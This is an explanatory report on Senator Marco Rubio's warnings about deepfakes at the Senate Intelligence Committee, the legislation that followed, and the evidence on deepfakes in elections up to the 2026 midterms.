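# Marco Rubio on deepfakes and technology competition with China at the Senate Intelligence Committee, 2018–2024

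## What does the Senate Intelligence Committee do, and what posts did Rubio hold on it?

Marco Rubio, a Republican, represented Florida in the US Senate from 2011 to January 2025 and then became Secretary of State. He sat on the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence ("the committee"), which oversees the American intelligence agencies. In 2018 and 2019 he warned publicly that America's adversaries could use deepfakes against its elections and national security. A deepfake is video, audio or an image made or altered with machine learning so that a real person appears to say or do something they did not. Rubio was then one of the committee's fifteen members, held no leadership post on it, and spoke for himself. He led the committee as acting chairman from May 2020, and was its vice chairman, the senior member of the minority party, from February 2021 to January 2025. While he held these posts,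 his main concern was China.

### What the committee oversees

The Senate set up the committee in May 1976, after a temporary committee under Senator Frank Church exposed abuses by the CIA and other agencies. Its founding resolution, which appears with later amendments in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, covers the CIA, the National Security Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the intelligence work of departments such as State, Justice and the Treasury. Together these bodies form the intelligence community, 18 organisations that the Director of National Intelligence coordinates. The committee holds hearings, investigates, and can subpoena witnesses and documents. It also reviews the President's civilian nominees for senior intelligence posts.

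The committee has authority over the intelligence agencies, but not over social media companies or the conduct of elections, which mostly belong to other Senate committees. If an intelligence bill covers matters under another committee's jurisdiction, that committee's chairman can usually demand ten days to consider the passage and propose amendments. The Intelligence Committee can therefore order the agencies to study or report on deepfakes fairly easily, but it has a much harder time regulating the people who make or spread them.

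### What a chairman and a vice chairman can do

At the start of each Congress, the Senate's majority leader picks the Intelligence Committee's chairman and the minority leader picks its vice chairman. On other Senate committees, Republican members normally elect their own chairman or senior minority member, subject to a vote of all Republican senators, according to the Congressional Research Service (2021), Congress's nonpartisan research staff.

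The chairman effectively controls the committee's agenda. Under the committee's rules, published in the Congressional Record as *U.S. Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Rules of Procedure* (2025), the chairman calls meetings and presides over them. Five members can force a meeting, but only after asking in writing and waiting seven days for the chairman to act.

The vice chairman, who comes from the minority party, has powers that the senior minority member of most committees lacks. The vice chairman presides when the chairman is away, whereas on most Senate committees the next senator of the majority does. The U.S. Senate printed this rule for the vice chairman in 2023, while Rubio held the post. The vice chairman also controls at least 40 percent of the money for staff and can sign subpoenas that the committee has authorised. Five members who want an investigation may take their request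 to either the chairman or the vice chairman. Under the 2025 rules, the two must also agree before the committee starts an audit, sends anyone on official travel, or shares classified material beyond a short list of permitted recipients.

A vice chairman still cannot pass anything alone, because the majority party holds one more seat than the minority and most decisions go by majority vote. In May 2024, Rubio and the seven other Republicans voted against an amendment on staff pay at a privacy oversight board and lost 9 to 8. The think tank CNAS (2019) urged the House of Representatives to adopt both the vice chairman's title and the one-seat majority for its own intelligence committee, arguing that they would help the parties work together.

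Both leaders may also hear secrets that other members do not. The President must ordinarily tell the whole committee about covert actions, which are operations abroad that conceal the American role. In extraordinary circumstances, the President may tell only the "Gang of Eight", made up of the two party leaders in each chamber and the chairman and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2019), the President must explain the restriction in writing, and after 180 days must either open the matter to all members of the committees or explain why it stays closed.

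A looser custom, the "Gang of Four", covers other very sensitive work, often programmes for collecting intelligence. Officials brief only the four committee leaders, and they do so orally. Critics complained that senators cannot oversee much if they cannot take notes or consult a lawyer or colleagues. Defenders answered that secrecy protects ongoing operations and that the leaders can object directly to the President.

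Rubio gained access to the leaders' briefings in 2020. Before then, as an ordinary member, he received the briefings that the agencies gave to the full committee, so his deepfake warnings from that period may well have drawn on classified material, though not on the leaders' briefings.

### Rubio's path to the leadership

Richard Burr of North Carolina, the Republican chairman, stepped aside while under federal investigation over stock sales. His last day as chairman was Friday 15 May 2020. Jalonick (2020), in *Rubio named acting chair of Senate intelligence panel*, reported that agents had arrived at Burr's home with a warrant to search his cellphone. The Justice Department closed its investigation in January 2021 without charging him.

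On 18 May 2020, Majority Leader Mitch McConnell named Rubio acting chairman. In the Senate Republican Leader's *McConnell Selects Senator Marco Rubio as Acting Intelligence Committee Chairman* (2020), McConnell twice called the post a "temporary assignment" and cited Rubio's length of service on the committee. Rubio was third in seniority, according to Roll Call's *Rubio named acting Senate Intelligence chairman*, behind Burr and Jim Risch of Idaho. McConnell probably passed over Risch because he already chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, and the Senate restricts which other committees an intelligence chairman may lead. Roll Call also reported that Republicans had expected Rubio to take their top seat on the committee in the next Congress anyway. Neither McConnell's statement nor the coverage mentioned deepfakes as a reason for the choice.

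Rubio served as acting chairman but never held the full title. He was still acting chairman on 14 January 2021, when the Office of Senator Mark Warner published *Rubio, Warner Statement on Postponement of Avril Haines Hearing* (2021). Democrats won control of the Senate that month, and in early February the vice chairman, Mark Warner of Virginia, became chairman, as WSLS's *Mark Warner named chair of Senate Intelligence Committee* (2021) reported. Rubio became vice chairman, and by 10 February the two were signing under their new titles, in the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *SSCI Chair & Vice Chair Statement on Anne Neuberger Tapped to Lead* (2021). Rubio remained vice chairman until January 2025, when Republicans regained the majority, Tom Cotton of Arkansas became chairman and Rubio left for the State Department.

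Rubio set the committee's agenda for less than nine months. For the next four years, when the committee did much of its work on China and technology, he shared the leadership with a Democrat whose party held the majority.

### How an Intelligence Authorization Act is made

The committee works mainly through the Intelligence Authorization Act, a yearly law that authorises the intelligence agencies' funding and sets their duties. Under the 1976 resolution, the Senate is not supposed to appropriate money for these agencies until it has passed a bill authorising the spending, so they have good reason to take the committee's instructions seriously.

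Staff draft the bill in private, and the chairman and vice chairman present it to the members as a joint text. The committee then votes on amendments and the full bill in a closed meeting, and publishes a report on the result. The House intelligence committee writes its own bill, and the public sees little of the debate there either. In the public transcript of the House committee's *Intelligence Authorization Markup* (2025), a single notice of classification replaces pages 67 to 106.

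Much of the substance of each bill is in a classified annex that the public cannot read. The annex contains the spending figures for intelligence programmes, and those figures have the force of law. Committees have also used annexes to give agencies orders. The Federation of American Scientists drew attention to one from fiscal year 2015 that required five agencies, including the CIA, to produce plans for joining a shared computing system. Any senator may read the annex under the committee's security rules.

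Finally, the two intelligence committees negotiate a common text and usually attach it to the annual defence bill. They do this for convenience. Congress had enacted a defence authorisation for 64 fiscal years in a row by fiscal year 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), so members often try to add other legislation to it. Congress passed the 2025 intelligence act this way. The 2026 intelligence act also became a division of that year's defence act, after negotiations that the two committees described in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*.

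### Why credit is hard to assign

All this makes it difficult to attribute a given provision to Rubio, but the public record of the committee's meeting of 22 May 2024 is unusually full. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4443, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024) lists 22 amendments that the committee adopted together, with the sponsors of each. Rubio was the sole sponsor of five. One restricted the admission of certain foreign nationals to the national laboratories, and the others concerned terrorist groups and the display of flags at intelligence buildings. He cosponsored four more. Warner sponsored the amendment closest to deepfakes, which was to protect the technical markers that show whether media is authentic or machine-manipulated.

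It is harder to tell who proposed a provision in the base text, "the Chairman's and Vice Chairman's bill", than who proposed an amendment. The base text included a provision to strengthen the role of the outside advisers who appear before the secret court that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, wrote in a statement attached to the report that many of these changes had originated in his own 2017 bill, and he thanked Warner and Rubio for continuing to push for them. Without his statement, a reader would probably have credited Warner and Rubio with originating the changes.

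Votes on the whole bill are even weaker evidence of a senator's views on its provisions. Rubio voted against a Wyden amendment on job protections for intelligence employees, which passed 10 to 7, and signed a statement with two colleagues calling it a risk to national security. He then voted for the bill that contained it, which the committee approved 17 to 0.

Not every year's report gives even this much detail. The *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) again records that the committee adopted 22 amendments in one vote, but this time it names no sponsor or subject for any of them. Attributing a provision to Rubio is fairly secure where he was the sole sponsor of the amendment or had earlier introduced a bill with matching language. A line in the joint text shows only that he was willing to put his name to it. Outsiders cannot tell what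 he may have won in a classified annex.

### How people made deepfakes in 2018, and how they make them now

The deepfakes that alarmed Rubio in 2018 were mostly face swaps. To make one, a person gathered many images, often hundreds or thousands, of both the face in the video and the face that would replace it. They then used both sets to train a neural network, a program that learns from examples. A shared encoder compressed any face into a short list of numbers, and two decoders each learned to rebuild one person's face from such a list.

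Because both faces shared a single encoder, its output came to represent what they had in common, such as expression, head angle and lighting, while each decoder learned one person's features. After training, the maker ran each frame of the first person through the encoder and then through the *second* person's decoder. This produced the second person's face with the first person's expression, ready to paste back into the frame. The method did not change the voice, so a fake speech still needed an impersonator or borrowed audio.

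Making deepfakes took some programming skill at first. FakeApp, a free desktop program released in January 2018, let anyone with a suitable graphics card and some patience do the same steps by clicking buttons.

The Congressional Research Service's *Deep Fakes and National Security* (2019) described another technique, the generative adversarial network. One network produces forgeries while a second tries to detect them, and the forgeries improve with each round of detection. People used this method to make convincing portraits of people who do not exist. Strictly speaking, these portraits are not deepfakes because they show no real person, but many writers use the word for both.

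By 2026, making a deepfake takes little work. Voice-cloning software can read any typed sentence in a person's voice from a short sample, sometimes only seconds long. Video generators can turn a written description or a single photograph into a realistic clip with matching speech, and the user doesn't have to train a model.

### Election interference and election influence

Whether a deepfake threatens an election depends partly on what counts as a threat. Election *interference* means attacking voting systems or voter records, while election *influence* means trying to change what voters believe. Russia did both in 2016. Its officers broke into Illinois's voter-registration database, and its operatives posed as Americans on social media. Politicians and journalists often call both "interference".

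A faked video of a candidate counts as influence, because it can change minds but cannot alter a vote count. A deepfake could also be used for interference, for example by cloning an election official's voice to get a password from a colleague.

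## What did Rubio warn about deepfakes in 2018 and 2019, and what followed?

Rubio raised deepfakes at the committee on 15 May 2018, during the confirmation hearing of William Evanina, President Trump's nominee to lead the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which coordinates the government's defences against foreign spying. Evanina had already run the center for almost four years. Rubio began with the Chinese phone maker ZTE and Made in China 2025, the Chinese government's plan to lead in chosen advanced industries. He then asked whether Evanina knew the term "deep fakes", which he did not.

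### The exchange with Evanina

The Senate Intelligence Committee's official transcript, *Nomination of William R. Evanina* (2018), records Rubio's full explanation of deepfakes. He defined them as the ability to manipulate sound, images or video to make someone appear to do something they hadn't done. He said machine learning and face-mapping software had made this cheap and easy, and that people were already using it against private individuals. He warned that a government could do far more harm with it, especially to American politics.

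Rubio warned that a foreign intelligence agency might fake a video of an American politician taking a bribe or using a racial epithet, a US soldier massacring civilians overseas, or an official admitting to a secret plot. It might also fake a video of a prominent official discussing a coming disaster, which could cause a panic.

Rubio thought much of the damage would come from the timing. If the video came out on the eve of an election, the media would quickly repeat it, nobody could stop it spreading on social networks, and it would reach people already inclined to believe outrageous things. The election would be over before experts could finish the long analysis needed to expose the fake, and millions would have seen an image they wanted to believe because they already disliked the person in it. He called this "the next wave of attacks against America and Western democracies", and asked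 whether anyone in the government was working on it.

Evanina answered yes, and said the whole intelligence community and federal law enforcement were trying to understand adversaries' capabilities and predict what they might do next, particularly in the 2018 and 2020 elections. This was not much of an answer, since he named no programme or agency and had not recognised the word "deepfake" a few minutes earlier. However, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had been funding research on detecting manipulated images and video since 2016.

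Much of what Rubio said closely follows *Deepfakes*, an article by two law professors (Chesney and Citron, 2018) that the national security site Lawfare had published in February. *Deepfakes* also defines the technology as the manipulation of "sound, images, or video" and also pairs machine learning with facial-mapping software. Its list of possible fakes includes bribes, racial epithets, soldiers killing civilians, officials "admitting" to a plan, emergency officials announcing a missile strike, and an audio clip released on the eve of an election. Rubio did not name Chesney or Citron at the hearing. Senators often take their questions from published work, but the overlap affects how much weight to give his warning, because nearly every specific in his remarks had been on a public website for almost three months, even though he had access to classified briefings.

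### The Heritage speech

On 19 July 2018 Rubio made the case at greater length at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington. The event announcement, *Deep Fakes* (Heritage Foundation, 2018), lists him as the keynote speaker. The event took its full title from *Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2018), a law paper dated five days earlier.

Rubio argued that attacking the United States had become easier. An enemy once needed ten aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons and long-range missiles, he said, according to *‘Deep Fake’ Technology Is a Threat to National Security* (del Guidice, 2018), a report for Heritage's own news site. Now it needed only access to American internet, banking or electrical systems, and increasingly only a realistic fake video. He said that the capability and willingness already existed and "all that is missing is the execution". He considered Russia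 the most likely culprit, but said it could be anybody. He expected the media to spread the fake because conflict drove political coverage, and he thought most people who saw it on television would believe it. If it appeared a night or two before the vote, he warned, it could change the result.

He had explained the problem of timing most clearly that same month at another think tank, the Atlantic Council. He asked the audience to imagine a fake video of himself or Warner released just before a vote. Even if he could show it was fake, it would be too late, he said, according to FCW's *Rubio warns on 'deep fakes' in disinformation campaigns*.

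Rubio thought an attacker could succeed with a fake that neither favoured a candidate nor changed the election result, if enough people came to doubt that result. He told the Heritage audience that Russia's main aim in 2016 had been to leave the next president, whoever it was, under a cloud of controversy. US intelligence agencies had concluded in January 2017 that Vladimir Putin also preferred Donald Trump.

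The comparison with aircraft carriers is fair on price, because FakeApp was free, but it doesn't show how much harm an attack would do. Unlike a missile, a fake video works only if enough people believe it before someone corrects it. The argument therefore depends heavily on Rubio's claims about the media and the public, which he mostly just asserted in del Guidice's account.

His claim about willingness is also weaker than it looks. Russia showed in 2016 that it would try to influence American voters, but it used stolen emails and fake social media accounts, which were cheap and needed no machine learning. An attacker who already has those tools needs some reason to prefer a deepfake. Rubio presumably thought that people trust video more than text. The technology was also not quite as good in 2018 as he suggested. FCW noted that a careful observer could still spot the manipulation in many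 cases. Rubio had better grounds for saying that fakes would improve, because hobbyists were already making them for fun with off-the-shelf software, and a state would have far more money.

Rubio described an alarming threat but proposed modest remedies. He admitted that he did not have all the answers, but he wanted to make people aware of the threat and to educate television producers, editors and politicians about it. He also wanted a discussion of how to balance privacy and free speech with the duty to protect the country. In the remarks that del Guidice reported, he did not propose a law.

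If a correction always comes too late, a warning is useful only if people hear it before they see the fake, so raising awareness at least fits the argument. But Chesney and Citron had pointed out a drawback in February that Rubio left out of his remarks to Evanina. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, they can more easily refuse to believe genuine recordings. The two professors coined the term *liar's dividend* for the advantage a person gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake. A campaign to educate the public about deepfakes could increase that advantage.

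### The letters to eleven platforms

On 2 October 2019, Rubio and Warner, then the committee's vice chairman, wrote to Facebook, Twitter, YouTube, Reddit, LinkedIn, Tumblr, Snapchat, Imgur, TikTok, Pinterest and Twitch. According to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rubio Express Concern over Growing Threat Posed by Deepfakes* (2019), they wanted the companies to develop common standards for sharing, removing, archiving and countering synthetic media as soon as possible, given the foreign threat to the coming election.

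At the Evanina hearing, Rubio had mainly feared that people would believe a fake, but now he and Warner stressed that the public might stop trusting real recordings, which would have "a corrosive impact on our democracy".

They asked each company seven questions, including whether users could post intentionally misleading synthetic media, whether the company could detect it and keep copies to recognise it again, and whether outside researchers could study those copies. They also asked how the company would judge a complaint from someone who said a recording of them was fake, and how it would tell users that it had removed or replaced a fake. Another question was about recommendation algorithms, which might promote a deepfake simply because it attracted views. The last question extended beyond deepfakes to any wholly fabricated content, such as false articles made to look like news.

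Gary Shiffman, a former Homeland Security official who taught at Georgetown University, told Nextgov that any policy on deepfakes depends on being able to identify them, which computers could not yet do well (*Lawmakers Press Social Media Giants to Confront Deepfake Threats*). Google had released a large set of sample deepfakes the week before to help researchers build detectors. In September, Facebook had announced a detection contest with $1 million in prizes. Facebook hired more than 3,000 actors and made 115,000 ten-second videos for the contestants, according to Fortune (2020).

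The June 2020 results supported Shiffman. Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) reported that more than 2,000 people took part and that the best model correctly classified 65.18 percent of a set of unseen videos. Random guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time if half the videos in a set were fake.

Still, the objection is weaker against some of what the senators asked for. A company doesn't need a detector to take a complaint from the person in the video, and human fact-checkers can judge a clip that has already attracted attention. But a company can't catch a fake in its first few hours this way, which was the case that worried Rubio most.

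The senators could not compel anyone to answer a letter, and the companies' written replies attracted little public notice. Several companies did change their rules before the 2020 election. In January 2020 Facebook said it would remove videos, other than parody and satire, that were made or altered with AI and could mislead an ordinary viewer into thinking someone had said words they had not. In February YouTube said it would remove manipulated video that misled viewers and risked serious harm, and Twitter said it would label deceptively altered media and remove the most dangerous. TikTok banned misleading synthetic media in August.

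It is unclear how much the letters contributed to this. The companies were already under pressure from a House hearing on deepfakes in June 2019 and from a video that had circulated that May. Millions of people saw the video, which had been doctored to make House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's speech sound slurred. The senators did not get the common standard they had asked for. Facebook's new rule did not cover the Pelosi video because its maker had used ordinary editing rather than AI, whereas Twitter's rule applied to both methods.

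### The first federal law on deepfakes

On 20 December 2019 President Trump signed the annual defence act, which contained that year's Intelligence Authorization Act. Two sections of it were the country's first federal law on deepfakes, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *First Federal Legislation on Deepfakes Signed Into Law* (2019).

Section 5709 gave the Director of National Intelligence 180 days to report to the two intelligence committees on how foreign governments were using or could use deepfakes. The Director had to assess what China and Russia could produce and detect, and identify the government bodies, companies and universities that had helped them. The report also had to cover possible countermeasures, any new legal powers the agencies needed, and how quickly and confidently they could tell whether a recording was fake. These requirements greatly expanded on the question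 Rubio had asked Evanina.

The same section requires the Director to notify the committees of foreign deepfakes aimed at American elections or domestic politics whenever two conditions are met. There must be credible information that a foreign entity has used, is trying to use or will try to use deepfakes or machine-written text for this purpose, and the Director must be able to attribute the campaign to a foreign government, one of its affiliates or a foreign individual. WilmerHale described attribution as a separate reason for notifying Congress, but the U.S. Code's *Report on deepfake technology, foreign weaponization of deepfakes, and related notifications* joins the two conditions with "and". The Director therefore need not report a fake whose origin the agencies can't establish, which is the kind a competent foreign service would try to make. The section does not require anyone to warn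 the public.

Section 5724 required the Director to run a competition for technology that could detect deepfakes automatically, with up to $5 million in prizes. Neither section made it illegal to create or post a deepfake. In Texas, it had been a crime since September 2019 to make a deepfake video and have it published within 30 days of an election in order to injure a candidate or influence the result. The penalty was up to a year in jail.

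### Where the text came from

The wording of both sections came from the House. Stephanie Murphy, a Florida Democrat, had drafted a reporting requirement by 3 July 2018, seven weeks after the Evanina hearing and about two weeks before the Heritage speech. Her *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 115–80* (2018) would have required the Director to report on foreign uses of deepfakes, on countermeasures, and on which agency should take the lead. That September, she joined Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Carlos Curbelo, a Florida Republican, in writing to the Director, Dan Coats, to request a similar report by 14 December (Petersen, 2018, *House Lawmakers Urge Intelligence Community to Look Into ‘Deep Fake’ Tech*).

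By the next summer Schiff chaired the House intelligence committee. He introduced H.R. 3494, the House's intelligence bill, on 26 June 2019. The text in Bill Sponsor's *Damon Paul Nelson and Matthew Young Pollard Intelligence Authorization Act* (2019) shows that the bill already included the $5 million prize. An amendment added the reporting requirement. Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, proposed a report on the security implications of deepfakes and on Chinese and Russian efforts to weaponise them. She withdrew that proposal and co-led a longer one with Murphy, according to the list of amendments in the House Rules Committee's *H.R. 3494* (2019).

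The House debated the joint amendment on 16 July 2019. Murphy imagined a Russian deepfake of a presidential candidate accepting a bribe, and a Chinese one of an American commander committing a war crime. Schiff warned of a well-timed fake during an election or a diplomatic standoff. The examples and timing resemble Rubio's, but they resemble Chesney and Citron's just as much, and neither speaker mentioned Rubio. Nobody spoke against the amendment, and the House adopted it (Congressional Record, *Damon Paul Nelson and Matthew Young Pollard Intelligence Authorization Act*, 2019).

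Murphy's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 116–22* (2019) matches section 5709 almost word for word, including the duty to notify Congress. Both texts also define "machine-manipulated media" by reference to the section on the deepfakes prize, which was section 707 in the House bill printed on 12 July (U.S. House of Representatives, 2019) and became section 5724 in the enacted text.

The Senate passed its own deepfake bill, the Deepfake Report Act, by unanimous consent in October 2019. The bill assigned the reporting to the Department of Homeland Security. Its leading sponsors were Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat. FedManager's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Introduce Amendment Combatting Deepfakes in FY 2021 NDAA* reported that they offered it again as an amendment to the following year's defence bill. A version became law in January 2021.

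None of this language can be traced to Rubio. He may well have helped make the subject familiar in Congress, since he was speaking about it before Murphy drafted her first amendment. He may also have supported the House provisions in private when the two committees negotiated the final bill, but Burr and Warner led the Senate side.

### What became of the report and the prize

The Director's report was due on 17 June 2020, a month after Rubio became acting chairman, so the committee should have received it while he was leading it. Section 5709 required an unclassified report, with a classified annex if necessary, but did not require the Director to publish it, and the Director does not appear to have done so. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the agencies met the deadline or thought the threat as serious as Rubio did.

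The prize seems to have produced even less. C4ISRNET's *A new $5M competition to help the Pentagon detect deepfakes* (2019) reported that Congress had assigned the competition to IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency, and IARPA's *A new $5M competition to help the Pentagon detect deepfakes* (2019) repeated the news on the agency's website. There is no clear public sign that IARPA opened the competition or paid a winner. The law required the Director to carry out a prize programme, but it set only a maximum for the awards, and authorising money does not itself provide it.

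Section 5709 had also required the Director to send the committees any significant updates each year. Congress repealed this requirement in December 2022, according to the U.S. Code, just as AI image generators were becoming popular with the public. Rubio was vice chairman by then. The repeal may mean little, because intelligence acts regularly remove old reporting requirements. Congress kept the duty to notify the committees of foreign deepfakes aimed at elections, the part of the section most relevant to Rubio's warning.

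### Penalties for removing watermarks

By 2024, some AI companies had begun to mark what their systems produced. Some used watermarks, which are patterns hidden in an image or a sound that people don't notice but software can find. Others attached a signed record to the file, showing which program made it and how it has been edited since. Both methods help only if the mark survives, and people can often remove it by cropping, compressing or copying the file.

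Section 511 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024) would have prohibited people from concealing, subverting or circumventing these marks, and let the Attorney General enforce civil penalties. The committee's announcement, released by the Office of Senator Mark Warner as *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes FY25 Intelligence Authorization Act* (2024), described the target more narrowly, as services that deliberately help people remove the marks.

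Warner had sponsored the amendment on this subject. In his statement for the same announcement, Rubio singled out the ban on visitors from adversary countries at the national laboratories and did not mention deepfakes or watermarks.

The penalties would have applied to private companies and individuals, over whom the Senate Intelligence Committee has little authority. They appear to have been removed before Congress passed the final text in December 2024. The committee published that text as the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025). In April 2025, three other senators were still seeking a similar ban through the COPIED Act.

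## Have deepfakes harmed elections and security as Rubio predicted?

Rubio warned that convincing fakes would be cheap, that hostile states would use them, that people would believe them, that one released just before a vote could decide a close race, and that nobody was ready to respond. He was right about the cost, and by October 2026 Russia was very probably using deepfakes against American candidates. Nobody has shown that a deepfake changed the result of a national election, although researchers might not notice if one did. By 2024 the government had a plan for responding, but in 2025 it closed or cut most of the offices responsible for it.

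### The price of a fake

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, an American consultant who had worked for one of Biden's Democratic rivals, commissioned the recording. The man who made it told NBC News that the work took less than twenty minutes and cost a dollar. Biden won the primary easily. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025.

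Cloned voices are also convincing. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people. Listeners thought a clone and the original voice belonged to the same person about 80 percent of the time, and recognised a clone as artificial only about 60 percent of the time.

*Secret weapon or 'slopaganda'?* (Shuham, 2026) described a Republican group's advertisement showing a lifelike fake of Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio, stabbing at the leftover cake at a stranger's birthday party. It reported that campaigns can now make such video advertisements quickly and inexpensively too.

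### Russia and the 2026 midterms

The 2024 elections gave little sign that states would rely on deepfakes. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) reviewed the cases that WIRED magazine collected worldwide that year. They judged that about half were not meant to deceive anyone, and that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. The collection included only fakes that journalists noticed, so the study would miss any that spread unnoticed through private messages. Still, it supports the objection that an attacker with cheaper tools has little reason to prefer a deepfake.

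Russia's practice has since moved closer to what Rubio described. A Russian operation that researchers call Storm-1516 stages videos with actors and pays or persuades influencers to spread them. By 2026 it was using AI to swap the actors' faces, according to Darren Linvill of Clemson University, quoted in NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026). The technique is essentially the face swap of 2018, now used in better-scripted videos with a network to distribute them.

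On 20 October 2026, two weeks before the midterms, a new X account posted two videos falsely accusing James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of sexual assault. Fifteen accounts that Linvill identified as bots shared the post immediately, and three large accounts shared it about twelve hours later. One of the videos had roughly 857,000 views within a day. X suspended the original account and one of the large ones by late the next day, but copies of the videos were still available a week later. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) reported this and a similar video about Brown, which attributed invented claims to a former intern. Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at Dartmouth College, thought AI had probably generated or altered both, though he called the Brown video "fairly low-tech".

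View counts probably exaggerate how many people such videos reach. Another Russian network, Matryoshka, posted fake clips of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher telling Americans not to vote for Democrats. Its posts could get 200,000 views in an hour and then no more, with almost no likes or reposts, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026), which drew on reporting by Bloomberg. The network was apparently inflating the counts itself.

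American intelligence agencies also concluded in a classified report that Russia was behind an AI disinformation campaign. Mark Warner, again the committee's vice chairman, and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, described it to reporters. All of these were efforts to influence voters, and Himes said there was no sign that any foreign country was able or intended to interfere with voting itself.

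Other states seem to have spread disinformation without deepfakes. Ahmed (2026) recounted in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that OpenAI stopped Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to place almost 100 fabricated text stories by seven imaginary reporters with news outlets around the world.

### Most of the fakes were American

Rubio pictured a foreign intelligence service secretly releasing a single devastating video, but most of the AI-made political video that researchers documented in 2026 came openly from American campaigns and their allies.

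The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 33 advertisements made or altered with AI by May 2026, with about $20 million spent on them. By early September it had found 164, with just under $80 million spent (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, Wesleyan Media Project, 2026). About 69 percent of those did not disclose the use of AI. The final figure for the midterms was $187 million, more than 3,000 times the amount for 2024, and Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 percent of the advertisements, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). That would put the 2024 total at about $60,000. PolitiFact reported that both Democrats and Republicans had used the technology in the Texas primaries.

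These totals include advertisements with AI imagery other than deepfakes, such as one from the New York governor's race that starred the Tooth Fairy. But several advertisements showed real candidates saying things they had not said. In one, the campaign of Ken Paxton, Talarico's Republican opponent, showed Talarico defacing a Bible with crayon and saying that God was non-binary. In another, a fake Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania, said he had helped data centres after they gave him $5 million, and also told viewers that AI had made the advertisement. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) listed these and others. Four states prohibited some uses of deepfakes in political advertisements and 27 more required some form of disclosure, but no federal law dealt with them specifically.

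An openly sponsored advertisement is less dangerous in one respect than the video Rubio feared, because viewers can see who paid for it and trust it less. But a campaign, unlike a Russian bot network, can show it on television for weeks.

### Do people believe a fake video?

Rubio assumed that people would believe a video when they might doubt a written claim. The best-known test of this assumption does not support it. In a 2020 experiment reported in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger showed more than 5,700 Americans a news feed. Some were randomly assigned to see a faked video of a scandal involving Senator Elizabeth Warren, while others heard it as audio or read about it as text. Nearly half of those who saw the video believed that the scandal had happened, but about as many people believed the audio and the text.

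The generators of 2020 were much worse than today's, so this result may understate the effect of current deepfakes. More recently, *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reported three experiments with about 670 people in all. Participants watched a deepfake of a person confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, and some first read a warning that this particular video was fake. Many of those warned still relied on the confession when they judged the person's guilt, including some who said they believed the warning.

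Rubio argued that a correction would come too late, but even one that arrives before the video may not fully work. The samples were fairly small, though, and judging a stranger's guilt differs from choosing a senator, since most voters already have a party and an opinion of the candidate. "It is hard to persuade anybody of anything, ever," Linvill told NPR, and he thought the Russians mainly reinforced what people already believed. Lisa Kaplan, who founded the research company Alethea, thought the last posts before an election were meant to affect turnout by making people angry or afraid.

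### Doubting what is real

At least one prominent politician has tried to exploit the "liar's dividend", the advantage of being able to dismiss something genuine as a fake. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that AI had produced the crowd in a photograph of a Kamala Harris rally in Detroit, which thousands of people attended.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), tested whether such claims work. In five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, participants learned of a real scandal involving a politician, and some then read a statement in which the politician falsely dismissed the story as misinformation. These false claims won back some support when participants had read about the scandal, but the researchers found no clear benefit when participants had watched it on video.

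That protection may be weakening, because it depends on people assuming that video is hard to fake. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reported that experts feared voters would start to doubt genuine material as AI advertisements spread. Chatbots are little help to voters who want to check. Ahmed wrote that when the Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, tested popular chatbots in 2026, most could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even those they had created themselves. Nobody seems to have repeated the Schiff experiments at similar scale with an audience used to today's generators, so it is unclear how large the dividend is now.

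### Could a late fake decide a close race?

Slovakia is the most commonly cited case. Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, described it to the committee in May 2024 (Haines 2024, *DNI Haines Opening Statement as Delivered to the SSCI*). Two days before the parliamentary election of September 2023, someone released a fake audio recording in which a candidate discussed rigging the vote with a journalist. Experts quickly showed it was fake, but Slovak law restricts campaigning and media commentary for the 48 hours before the polls open, so news organisations struggled to tell people. The candidate then lost what Haines called "a very close election".

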